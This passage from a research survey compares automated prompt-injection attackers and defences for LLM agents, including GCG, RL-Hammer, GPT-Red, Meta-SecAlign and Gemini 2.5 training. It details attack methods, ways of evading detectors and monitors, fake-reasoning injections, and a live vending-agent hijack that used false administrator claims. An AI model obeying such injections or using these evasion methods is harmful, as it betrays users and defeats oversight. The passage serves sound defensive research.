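H is everything the agent has read and done so far, including the injection. If a token has a probability of 0.05 after the first instruction and 0.5 after the second, the score is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training discourages the token. After the average is subtracted, the scores are capped between −2 and 2 and count for a tenth of their value, so the outcome of the whole run still matters most.

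On Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning with the single reward lowered ChatInject's success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%, but benign utility fell from 61.9% to 59.8%. Adding the two checks and the token scores lowered the success rate further, to 1.4%, and raised benign utility to 65.0%, a gain of five tasks out of 97. Utility under attack improved more clearly, from 45.5% to 58.1%.

The next table compares the complete method with the defence available for each model. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow the instruction hierarchy.

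| Model | Added training | TAP | Genetic search | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
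| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

PIPETTE was the most robust in every case, with almost no loss of benign utility. Under attack, however, its Qwen3.6-27B agent finished fewer of the users' tasks than the undefended agent (90.0% compared with 97.5% during genetic search).

A static attack had already beaten an undefended Qwen3-4B on all 40 task pairs, so they are harder to defend than a random sample. But the attackers were weak, since a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the injections and made about 250 attempts per case. Chen and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and 800 attempts for their AgentDojo test. Genetic search succeeded in 5.0% of cases against PIPETTE's Qwen3.6-27B and 8.8% against SecPO's, but the attackers and cases differed, so the two rates can't be used to tell which model is more robust.

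### Coverage of channels

Varying the wording and strategy of injections may not make a model robust if they always arrive in the same place. In *TRACER*, Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems in which a misleading message followed the model's first answer. They counted an attack as successful if a correct answer became wrong. Across six checkpoints, the attacks succeeded 18% of the time when they appeared as follow-up messages and 53% when the same text appeared as a retrieved document.

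The model trained on retrieved documents had an attack success rate of 6.1% for documents but about 26% for tool outputs and messages from other agents. Training on both documents and tool outputs gave the lowest average attack success rate across all four channels, 13.9%. The experiments used template attacks on a 3-billion-parameter model. The channel, format and position of the text all changed together, so Mishra and colleagues can't say which of these the model was responding to.

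SecPO's training on single answers carried over to agents much better, possibly because it uses a separate role for untrusted data. Documents, emails and tool outputs all reach the model under the same label, so the model may not have to learn to distrust each kind separately.

Writing the training attacks as text isn't enough on its own either. Tamber and colleagues also trained scoring models on paraphrases, which gave weak and inconsistent gains in robustness.

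### Using internal access in the defender's loss

A developer who has the model's weights doesn't have to spend that advantage on the attack. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, used fixed text injections and put the internal access into the defender's loss. Activation consistency training (ACT) makes the hidden layers respond to an injected prompt as the original model's layers respond to the clean one:

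$$\mathcal L_{\text{ACT}}=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t\in T}\big\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})[\ell,t]-h_{\theta_0}(x_{\text{clean}})[\ell,t]\big\rVert^2$$

The vector h[ℓ, t] is the hidden state at layer ℓ and token t. The sum runs over every layer but only over T, the final tokens that the two prompts share. T typically contains about six tokens, mostly the markers that close the user's message and open the model's turn. ACT has the same target as SecPO, the undefended model on clean input, but applies it to activations before the model writes anything.

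Training reasoning models with ACT takes little compute. These models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, but ACT uses none of that text and takes one forward and one backward pass per example. Shah and colleagues compared it with output consistency training, which teaches the model to reproduce the original model's full reasoning and answer. Both methods used the same 500 injected prompts and 500 harmless ones.

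They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker with GRPO against each finished model. The attacker had eight attempts per case to make the model begin its answer with a particular word. For comparison, the last column gives ACT's average failure rate against static attacks with the same goal.

| Model | No defence, adaptive | Output consistency, adaptive | ACT, adaptive | ACT, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
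| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 80.6% | 63.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% | 94.4% | 59.3% | 0.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.9% | 42.6% | 49.5% | 34.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 57.4% | 37.0% | 39.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | 98.1% | 96.3% | 2.0% |

ACT clearly beat output consistency on three models. Phi-4 was an exception, but output consistency had left that model unfit for ordinary use, cutting its accuracy on clean classification tasks from 69.6% to 6.7%. Neither method protected Gemma, and another of Shah and colleagues' tables shows a 100% attack success rate for both. ACT also made models less useful, most visibly GPT-OSS-20B, whose MMLU score fell from 83.1% to 74.9%.

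The GPT-OSS-20B row also suggests that the adaptive attacker was weak. The attacker succeeded in 37.0% of cases with eight tries, while static templates averaged 39.3%, so its success rate understates how vulnerable the model is.

On Qwen3-8B, ACT stopped nearly all static attacks, but a small trained attacker still succeeded in more than half the cases. Meta-SecAlign, which was also trained only on fixed injections, showed the same pattern. Shah and colleagues tested only single answers, not agents, and they didn't train with ACT on injections from a search or RL attacker. Such a run would need no gradient attack, since a developer could take the injections from Chen and colleagues' released training set and change only the loss.

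## Attack tests on finished defences

Researchers can also keep a defence fixed and attack it with different methods. These tests can show whether a model that withstands gradient attacks also withstands text attacks, but not how the defence would have turned out if it had been trained against a different attacker.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team used a genetic search, an RL attacker, human contestants and GCG, and chose the methods they thought most likely to work on each defence. The table leaves out the contestants, who broke every scenario in their competition.

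| Defence | How it works | Attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found with gradients | GCG | 96% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found with gradients | RL | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupt the internal representations behind harmful answers | RL | 100% |
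| StruQ | Fine-tunes the model to ignore instructions in text marked as data | RL | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore fixed injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate model to flag suspicious text | Search | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the data stops a detector model from repeating a secret key | RL | Over 80% |
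| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | Search | 76% |

These rates aren't comparable between defences, because the benchmarks and the attackers' goals differed. For Data Sentinel, the figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker wanted it to do. The attackers also had large budgets, with 32 sessions of five attempts per case for the RL attacker, and the search attacker could see the detectors' confidence scores. When the search attacker knew how MELON worked, its success rate rose to 95%, because it could write injections instructing the model to do something harmless during the second run.

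Data Sentinel caught almost all GCG attacks in its original evaluation, but the RL attacker got past it in every case by redefining the user's task in plausible language.

Nasr and colleagues distrust gradient attacks on text partly because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. Their experiments don't test this judgement much, because they ran GCG against only one defence, RPO, where it did almost as well as the RL attacker.

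### GCG and text search against the same agents

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares GCG and TAP's tree search more directly, using both to attack tool-using agents on 80 AgentDojo cases. In one version the attacker knew the user's exact task, while in the universal version it had to find text that worked across many tasks.

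The researchers ran each attack four times and tested every resulting injection six times. The table gives the average success rate for a single trial.

| Target | Attack | Known task | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GCG | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | TAP, with GPT-5 writing the attacks | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | TAP, with GPT-5-mini writing the attacks | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 | GCG strings built on open models | Under 1% | Under 1% |
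| GPT-5 | TAP, with GPT-5 writing the attacks | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | TAP, with GPT-5-mini writing the attacks | 2.8% | 0.4% |

When GPT-5 wrote the attacks, TAP succeeded about twice as often as GCG against Qwen. When the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote them, TAP's universal attacks did worse than GCG's, so the advantage of text search depends on the model that writes the text. Against GPT-5, universal TAP succeeded in only 4.7% of single trials but broke 30% of the cases at least once over four runs.

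Gradients can't pass through a tool call, so Hofer and colleagues stopped the agent just after it read the injection and optimised for only its next message. Targeting a sentence in which the agent agrees to carry out the attacker's task worked better than targeting the exact tool call, although an agent that agrees may still fail to act. The method assumes that the attacker knows the agent's system prompt and tool descriptions.

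On an H200 GPU, GCG took about 1.5 hours to build an injection for a known task, and TAP took 0.6 hours. For universal attacks, the times were 21.9 and 2.4 hours. (These times don't show the price of TAP's calls to GPT-5.)

GCG's gradients may not have helped. Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient-based shortlist with random tokens on two of AgentDojo's four sets of tasks and kept everything else the same. The attack succeeded about 33% of the time with random tokens and 25% with gradients.

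Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, found much the same on 50 simpler injection tasks. The gradient-guided and random searches reached nearly equal losses when averaged over several starting strings. Both searches used the model's token probabilities to choose among candidates, but the random search needed no gradients.

### Text attackers against hardened models

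GCG also did badly against Meta-SecAlign in Wen and colleagues' tests on the two-tool InjecAgent benchmark. It succeeded in 21% of cases against the 8-billion-parameter version and 5% against the 70-billion-parameter version. An RL-Hammer attacker trained against the smaller version succeeded in 98% of cases, and in 99% against the larger version, which it had not attacked during training. A developer who tested the larger version only with GCG would have thought it very robust.

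Wen and colleagues trained other attackers against closed models from 2024 and 2025. These attackers' success rates were 72% on GPT-5, 77% on Claude 4 Sonnet, 83% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 92% on both GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, apparently with one injection per case.

RL-Hammer's success rates were lower on AgentDojo, where agents have many more tools. It reached 51% against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the same agents completed the attacker's tasks only 63% and 40% of the time when the user openly asked for them. Many of the failures therefore came from tasks that the agents couldn't or wouldn't do for anyone.

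AutoInject, the RL attacker that trains on one case at a time, also broke Meta-SecAlign's larger version, though less often. With up to 260 queries per case, it succeeded in 21.9% of a set of hard AgentDojo tasks, while the best template succeeded in 3.1%. These percentages are consistent with seven successes and one success in 32 cases, so the estimate is rough. RL-Hammer was tested on different tasks, so we can't compare its success rate with AutoInject's to determine which attacker is stronger.

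Chen, Zhang and Tramèr also tested AutoInject on a much larger set of 949 AgentDojo cases. It succeeded in 58.0% of them against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% against GPT-5-nano, compared with 23.6% and 1.6% for the best templates.

### Which attacks transfer to other models

An outsider who can't attack a model directly can develop attacks on another one. Hofer and colleagues took GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models, using 20 of the AgentDojo cases. Success rates were 22% to 36% on larger Qwen models, but below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, they were 1.9% for injections written for a known task and 7.7% for universal ones. An outsider could also select the injections that work on their own copy of Qwen3-4B, so testing only those isn't unrealistic.

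In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) tested transfer with an RL attacker called Slingshot, which converses directly with an agent and tries to make it misuse its tools. All the data the agent reads is clean, so this is closer to a jailbreak than to an indirect prompt injection. They trained Slingshot against Qwen2.5-32B, and it succeeded against that model in 67.0% of attempts on 41 unseen tasks.

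The next table compares how well the attacks transferred. "Related models" come from the same company or share a base model. The AutoInject row covers eight pairs of user and injected tasks from across AgentDojo.

| Attack | Developed against | Related models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 models | Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Qwen3-4B | 22–36% | 1.9–7.7% | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| RL-Hammer | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 99% | 4% | 0–1% | 11–36% |
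| RL-Hammer | GPT-4o | 94% | 56% | 1–7% | 0–38% |
| AutoInject | GPT-5-nano | 20–48% | 56% | – | – |
| Slingshot | Qwen2.5-32B | 14–45% | 56% | 0.3% | 0% |

Text attacks often did far better than GCG on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but some of that success had little to do with transfer. Gemini carried out Slingshot's tasks 40.7% of the time when an untrained attacker simply asked, so training added only about 15 percentage points.

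AutoInject's results depended heavily on the tasks. Its strings succeeded against Gemini in 55.8% of trials on the eight pairs, but in 1.7% when the injected task stayed the same. One recurring pattern worked on up to 70 task pairs against Gemini, so a few unusually effective strings may account for much of the transfer.

Readable text doesn't automatically transfer well either. When Wen and colleagues trained RL-Hammer only on an undefended Llama model, it succeeded in 2% of cases against GPT-4o-mini. GCG's best transferred strings did about as well, at 3%. Adding Meta-SecAlign-8B as a second practice target raised RL-Hammer's rate to 41%. The choice of practice target seems to matter a lot, and most rows in the table differ in both the attack and the practice target.

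Even closely related models can have different weaknesses. An RL-Hammer attacker trained against GPT-5-mini succeeded in 92% of cases against that model but in none against GPT-5. An attacker trained against both models succeeded in 72% of cases against GPT-5.

Slingshot also succeeded in 39.2% of attempts against Meta-SecAlign-8B, compared with 11.5% against the Llama model it is based on. Nellessen and Kachman suggest that training against prompt injections may have weakened the model's other safeguards. But they put the attacker's messages in the user role, which Meta-SecAlign is trained to treat as trusted, rather than in its separate role for untrusted data. Their result therefore doesn't measure how well Meta-SecAlign resists injections, though it is a reason to test such models for jailbreaks too.

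### What an outsider would need

An outsider needs the weights of the target model or a closely related model to use GCG. A small open model seems to be a poor substitute for a closed model from another company.

Black-box attackers need queries instead. RL-Hammer's settings are 310 injection goals, eight injections per goal and 40 passes through the data, which makes about 99,000 injections, each tried on both training targets. Wen and colleagues warn that a provider might notice so many attacks and ban the account. An attacker can avoid this by training against an open model. Slingshot's training took 156 GPU-hours on A100s and needed no access to the closed models it later attacked.

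The attacker also needs to know whether each attempt worked. Someone who tries to make an agent send an email can check whether it arrives. AutoInject's optional reward for letting the user's task succeed also requires knowing whether that task succeeded, which an outsider can rarely observe in someone else's agent. The attacker could get this information by building their own agent on the same commercial model and practising on it.

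Finally, the injection has to pass any filters in front of the agent. One common filter measures perplexity, which is high when a language model considers a text improbable. For a text of n tokens t₁ to tₙ, it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_{<i})\right)$$

A string's perplexity is 20 if every token has a probability of 1 in 20 given the tokens before it, and 10,000 if each probability is 1 in 10,000. GCG's unreadable strings tend to have high perplexity.

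Wen and colleagues tested this filter and three other detectors. The table gives the share of attacks each flagged and the attack success rate against an undefended Llama model.

| Attack | Perplexity filter | Llama Prompt Guard | Protect AI | Language model judge | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 85% | 80% | 100% | 99% | 32% |
| RL-Hammer | 0% | 16% | 17% | 85% | 100% |
| RL-Hammer, rewarded for evading the judge | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97% |

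The perplexity filter caught most GCG strings and none of RL-Hammer's text. RL-Hammer started from an ordinary language model, so it wrote fluent text even though it wasn't rewarded for fluency. But the last row isn't a fair comparison with GCG, because only RL-Hammer had a version trained to avoid detection. An attacker using GCG could also penalise improbable text during the search, though this would leave fewer strings to choose from.

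### White-box tests as a worst case

White-box tests are still worth running because an attacker with the weights can run every black-box attack and more. The best possible white-box attack therefore sets an upper limit on what any outsider could achieve. If the weights are public, the attacker who has them may well be an outsider. But GCG is only one white-box attack, so its failure doesn't establish that limit.

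StruQ and SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, illustrate the difference. According to *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), their original evaluations gave GCG success rates of 4% for StruQ and 0% for SecAlign. Those figures came mainly from a single injected instruction, to print one particular word. (Pandya and colleagues give a figure of about 60% for StruQ, possibly for a different version.)

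Pandya and colleagues broke SecAlign with the same simple instruction by changing what the search optimised. Their attack, ASTRA, first looks for tokens that make the model pay attention to the malicious instruction and ignore everything else. A language model has many attention heads, each of which spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens read so far. If J is the set of positions that contain the malicious instruction, ASTRA minimises

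$$\mathcal L_{\text{att}}=\sum_{h} w_h\Big(1-\sum_{j\in J}A_h[n,j]\Big)$$

Here A_h[n, j] is the attention that head h gives to token j when the model has read n tokens and is about to write the next one. The weight w_h measures how strongly a small change in that head's attention affects the probability of the attacker's target word. The researchers calculate it from gradients and set small values to zero. ASTRA then uses the resulting string as the starting point for ordinary GCG.

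Pandya and colleagues also varied the number of tokens the attacker could add around the instruction. The table gives the success rates on 40 cases for two defended models.

| Tokens before and after | Llama 3 8B, GCG | Llama 3 8B, ASTRA | Mistral 7B, GCG | Mistral 7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 5 and 20 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 10 and 20 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
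| 15 and 20 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

Even GCG did much better with a few more tokens. Their placement may matter more than their number, because the biggest jump in most columns came once the attacker could put tokens before the instruction. Hofer and colleagues saw a similar effect with the total fixed at 30 tokens. GCG succeeded in about 14% of trials with tokens on both sides of the instruction, 8% with all before it and 3% with all after it. A real email or web page has room for far more than 35 tokens, so a test with a short suffix can seriously underestimate the risk.

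*Claudini* (2026) describes stronger white-box attacks designed by AI agents. The agents started with code for more than 30 existing attacks. They repeatedly wrote a new version, measured how well it worked and used the result to plan the next one. Most improvements came from combining and tuning known methods.

The agents developed their best general method on three older open models by trying to make them output random sequences of tokens. The researchers then used it to build injections against Meta-SecAlign. It succeeded in all 50 cases against the larger version, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after extensive automatic tuning. The attacker still needed Meta-SecAlign's own gradients to build each string, so only the algorithm transferred between models.

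So gradient attacks can be strong, and GCG's 5% success rate is a poor guide to what an attacker with Meta-SecAlign's weights could do. *Claudini* argues that every new defence should have to withstand attacks designed this way. But the attacks in these tests again only had to make the model print one word, which is easier than making an agent call the right tool with the right details. Pandya and colleagues also assumed that their attacker had the full prompt, which they call "often unrealistic". Public weights don't reveal the private instructions a company adds to its agent.

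### Why a good test attacker may be a poor training attacker

A tester needs only one attack that works, but a developer training a model needs many different attacks and the resources to produce new ones as the model changes.

GCG's running time alone makes this difficult for agents. At 1.5 hours per injection, attacking each of the 560 task pairs in He and colleagues' training set once would take 840 GPU-hours, even for a model with 4 billion parameters. A universal attack would take 21.9 hours, but it would produce one pair of strings for the developer to reuse on every task.

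Once trained, RL-Hammer can produce injections with little compute, but its mode collapse does more harm in training than in a test. In He and colleagues' experiments, breaking more training tasks did not guarantee a more robust agent.

An attack can also be useful in training without being a realistic test. Training on embedding attacks made several models more resistant to readable jailbreaks, even though no outsider could send an embedding attack to an agent.

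Nasr and colleagues point to image classifiers, where training on attacks collected in advance gave little protection, while searching for new attacks throughout training gave meaningful robustness to the kinds of attack in the search. If the same holds for language models, a developer may do better with an attacker that is fast enough to rerun throughout training than with a slower one that breaks more cases. Nasr and colleagues also warn against treating their own automated attacks as a target for defences. A model trained to withstand one attacker may still fail against others, so developers need to reserve some attackers for testing.

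## Reports from production models trained against automated attackers

Google and OpenAI have both published accounts of training production models against automated prompt injections. Both used attackers that try out text and measure how the target responds, although each company holds its models' weights and could have trained on gradient attacks instead.

### Gemini 2.5: what Google trained on

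*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind prepared Gemini 2.5 for these attacks. In the tests, a user's conversation with an assistant contains a private detail such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of an email or calendar event that the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the private detail to the attacker through a function call. The attacker knows neither the detail nor the earlier conversation, so a single injection has to work in many conversations.

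Google built four attackers:

- In the actor-critic attack, one model writes an injection, the target returns the probability that the attack will succeed, and a second model suggests improvements.
- Beam search starts from a plain malicious request and adds random tokens to the end, keeping those that raise the probability of success.
- The third attacker is a version of TAP, the tree search first used for jailbreaks. It scores each attempt by how many edits would turn the target's output into the desired function call, because a judge model had trouble ranking the failures.
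- Linear generation shows a model some successful injections and asks it to adapt them to new scenarios, which produces thousands of varied examples.

The first two attackers have access to output probabilities, but none of the four uses gradients. Shi and colleagues tried GCG in preliminary tests and dropped it because beam search was more efficient at building injections that worked across different prompts.

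To make the training data, Google used the first three attackers to find successful injections and linear generation to generate more of them. To get a good answer for the model to learn from in each injected conversation, Google followed the untrusted text with a warning not to reveal private information and kept the answers in which the attack failed. A classifier removed any that still followed the injection. Google fine-tuned the model on the remaining answers and also trained it with reinforcement learning.

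### Gemini 2.5: results when the attackers adapted again

The training data included the email function but not the calendar function. Shi and colleagues ran the attacks from scratch against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had no injection defences, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the attack success rate of the best injection each attacker found.

| Function | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
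| Email | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Email | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Calendar | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |
| Calendar | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |

The average success rate fell from 89% to 42%, but much of the drop came from beam search, whose average fell from 87% to 2%. The average for the two attacks in ordinary language fell only from 91% to 62%. As with Meta-SecAlign, testing only with optimised tokens would have overstated the model's robustness. On the calendar function, TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its best injection, half as many as it had needed against Gemini 2.0.

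Static tests were misleading too. Google tested both models on 1,799 prompts that used functions not in the training data and contained injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had relied on this test alone.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable and Shi and colleagues did not test a version of it without that training. They suspect that the model's greater capability made attacks in ordinary language more effective. If so, the training helped more than the table shows.

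Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt lowered TAP's success rate on the calendar function from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, Gemini 2.0's rate was 10.8%, so on this function the warning made far more difference than the training. But an instruction never to reveal private information would also interfere when the user wants to share it.

Google reports no noticeable loss of general ability. Its evidence includes a public chatbot leaderboard score that matched those of other top models, but this score is a poor measure of how well an agent completes tasks when its data contains an injection.

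### How GPT-Red builds an attack

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to attack its own browser agent. GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, extends the approach to many kinds of agent. Wallace and colleagues started it from GPT-5.5 and trained it with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage of its recent production models.

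For indirect injections, one round of training works like this:

1. The developer takes an ordinary agent task, such as researching a topic on the web, and picks a model to defend.
2. The developer chooses a tool response or file that a stranger could plausibly have written, and a malicious goal such as sending a password to an outside server.
3. GPT-Red sees the user's latest message and the original content of the tool response or file. It writes an injection and tests it with a query tool, which runs the defender on the altered task and returns the result.
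4. GPT-Red revises the injection as often as its budget allows, then submits a final version.
5. Programs and language models check that the injection follows the rules. An invalid injection earns no reward.
6. The defender continues the task with the final injection in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the malicious goal is achieved, while the defender has to ignore the injection and finish the user's task.
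7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The validity checks keep the attacks realistic. A website's owner can change the text of a page, but not how an agent's search tool formats results. Without the checks, GPT-Red could earn rewards by exploiting access that no outsider would have. The checks can also enforce a maximum length or the normal format of a tool response.

The query tool lets GPT-Red combine training with search. It can write code that tests many variants at once, and in one task it tried five wordings five times each before choosing. In another, it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities. Wallace and colleagues tested the value of this feedback with an untrained attacker, which succeeded more often when it could revise its attacks in sequence than when it made the same number of independent attempts.

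GPT-Red's query tool returns token log-likelihoods, which can show that a failed attack came close, and sometimes a full record of what the defender did. GPT-Red therefore sees more than the defender's output text. But it receives no gradients or activations from the defender, so it is much closer to a black-box attacker than to GCG.

### Training against several defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, GPT-Red often converged on a narrow class of attacks, as academic RL attackers have. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against several defenders that were robust to different attacks, so that no single strategy would work on all of them.

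The researchers demonstrated the effect in a run with nine frozen defenders. Attacks that GPT-Red had developed for one defender did not always work on the other eight. They interpret this as evidence that GPT-Red looked for each model's particular weaknesses. This is weaker evidence of variety than PIPETTE's measurements of strategy coverage, because an attacker could use a different trick on each defender but repeat the same trick every time it attacks that defender.

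Wallace and colleagues also compared three training attackers in a smaller experiment on direct injections: a frozen language model instructed to attack, a frozen model that could also use the query tool, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender's robustness on held-out tests rose fastest and ended highest with the self-play attacker. In a related experiment, attackers trained against a fixed defender became good at breaking that defender but did worse on others and were more prone to mode collapse.

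These results favour an attacker that keeps learning over one that doesn't, at least when the user writes the injection. They don't show that self-play was responsible for GPT-5.6's robustness, because GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in GPT-Red's training. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate injections for GPT-5.6.

### What people write: the 2025 competition

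OpenAI tested GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 on scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues organised in late 2025. The competition's 464 contestants attempted 271,588 attacks on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. The organisers hid the models' names from the contestants.

A contestant's injection usually had to make the agent take a harmful action without any sign of it appearing in the agent's final answer to the user. Software checked the action in most scenarios, and a language model graded the answer.

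The published success rates are therefore lower than the rates at which agents took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions for the final answer, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, fewer than a quarter met those conditions, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

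Contestants broke even the most robust models in some scenarios. They broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The number of successful attacks on each model kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of attacks that worked.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate of all 13 models, although Google had used adversarial training to develop Gemini 2.5. This may be partly because the training that Shi and colleagues describe concerns function calls, while the model did worst when operating a computer, with a rate of 16.2%. But its rate in tool-calling scenarios was also high, at 8.9%, and it would still have had the highest rate of all the models without the computer-use scenarios.

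Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful was to imitate the agent's reasoning, so that the agent would treat the attacker's plan as its own. It worked in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 3.2% overall. Telling the agent to skip its safety checks worked in 4.1%, and promising rewards or threatening punishment worked in 4.0%.

GPT-Red, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, learned to write fake reasoning, usually late in training, after simpler attacks had stopped working. Human contestants arrived at the same strategy, which is some of the best evidence that such an attacker can produce the kind of injection outsiders write.

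The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks that had broken the open-weight model Qwen never worked on Opus 4.5. The attack that worked across 21 scenarios was one contestant's template. It presented the task as a simulation with its own control panel and broke nine models with only small changes. If training attacks follow the same pattern, a developer would learn more from attacks found against robust models, which supports OpenAI's decision to train GPT-Red against its strongest models.

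### GPT-Red against people and a live agent

Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red on their own copy of the competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants.

Several differences favoured GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 joined the competition late and received fewer attempts than the other models. GPT-Red had also trained against earlier OpenAI models, while the contestants didn't know which model they were attacking. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

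GPT-Red also attacked a working product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation and then sent its attack to the real agent. The attack included false information suggesting that it came from a trusted administrator. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. An outsider could have sent the same messages but would have had to build the simulation first.

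### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with several sets of attacks. The table converts all the results to attack success rates and shows whether the attacker could revise its attacks after seeing GPT-5.6's responses.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Revised against GPT-5.6? | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reasoning, direct injections | An earlier trained attacker | No | 4.1% |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Mostly GPT-Red | No | 11% to under 50% |
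| Competition scenarios, automated exercise | GPT-Red with its query tool | Yes | Under 4% per attempt |
| Competition attacks from 2025 | Human contestants | No | 0% |

The largest improvement was against fake-reasoning attacks, which GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of the time, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1 to follow the instruction hierarchy, but not on attacks from GPT-Red or its precursors. The two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI reports no results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks.

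Wallace and colleagues made the held-out tests difficult on purpose. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of training. Robustness on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%, so the training helped with attacks and tasks that GPT-5.6 had not seen, but many of the strongest attacks still worked.

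The automated exercise is the only test in the table in which the attacker could adapt. Its rate of under 4% is an average over attempts, so it can't be compared with the 84% of scenarios that GPT-Red broke on GPT-5.1. The attacker was GPT-Red, whose attacks GPT-5.6 had trained on, and a different attacker might have found weaknesses it missed.

A Gray Swan test with more recent human attacks gave a less favourable result than the 2025 set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan, the company behind the competition, selected from its contests in early 2026. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three GPT-5.6 models, was 27.0%. (Figures that Schneier relayed in July put the same model at 20.0% within 15 attempts, so the result varies with the attacks or the test settings.)

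### Why replayed attacks are weaker evidence

GPT-5.6 withstood every attack when OpenAI replayed the 2025 competition set; the one apparent success was a grading error. Attackers wrote them against other models, and when an attack failed, they could read the agent's response and try something else. Nobody revised the attacks in this way against GPT-5.6.

When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the models they were written for, many failed. In the Gemini results, old injections had an 18% success rate, far below the 94.6% for a new search on the calendar function, although the two tests used different scenarios.

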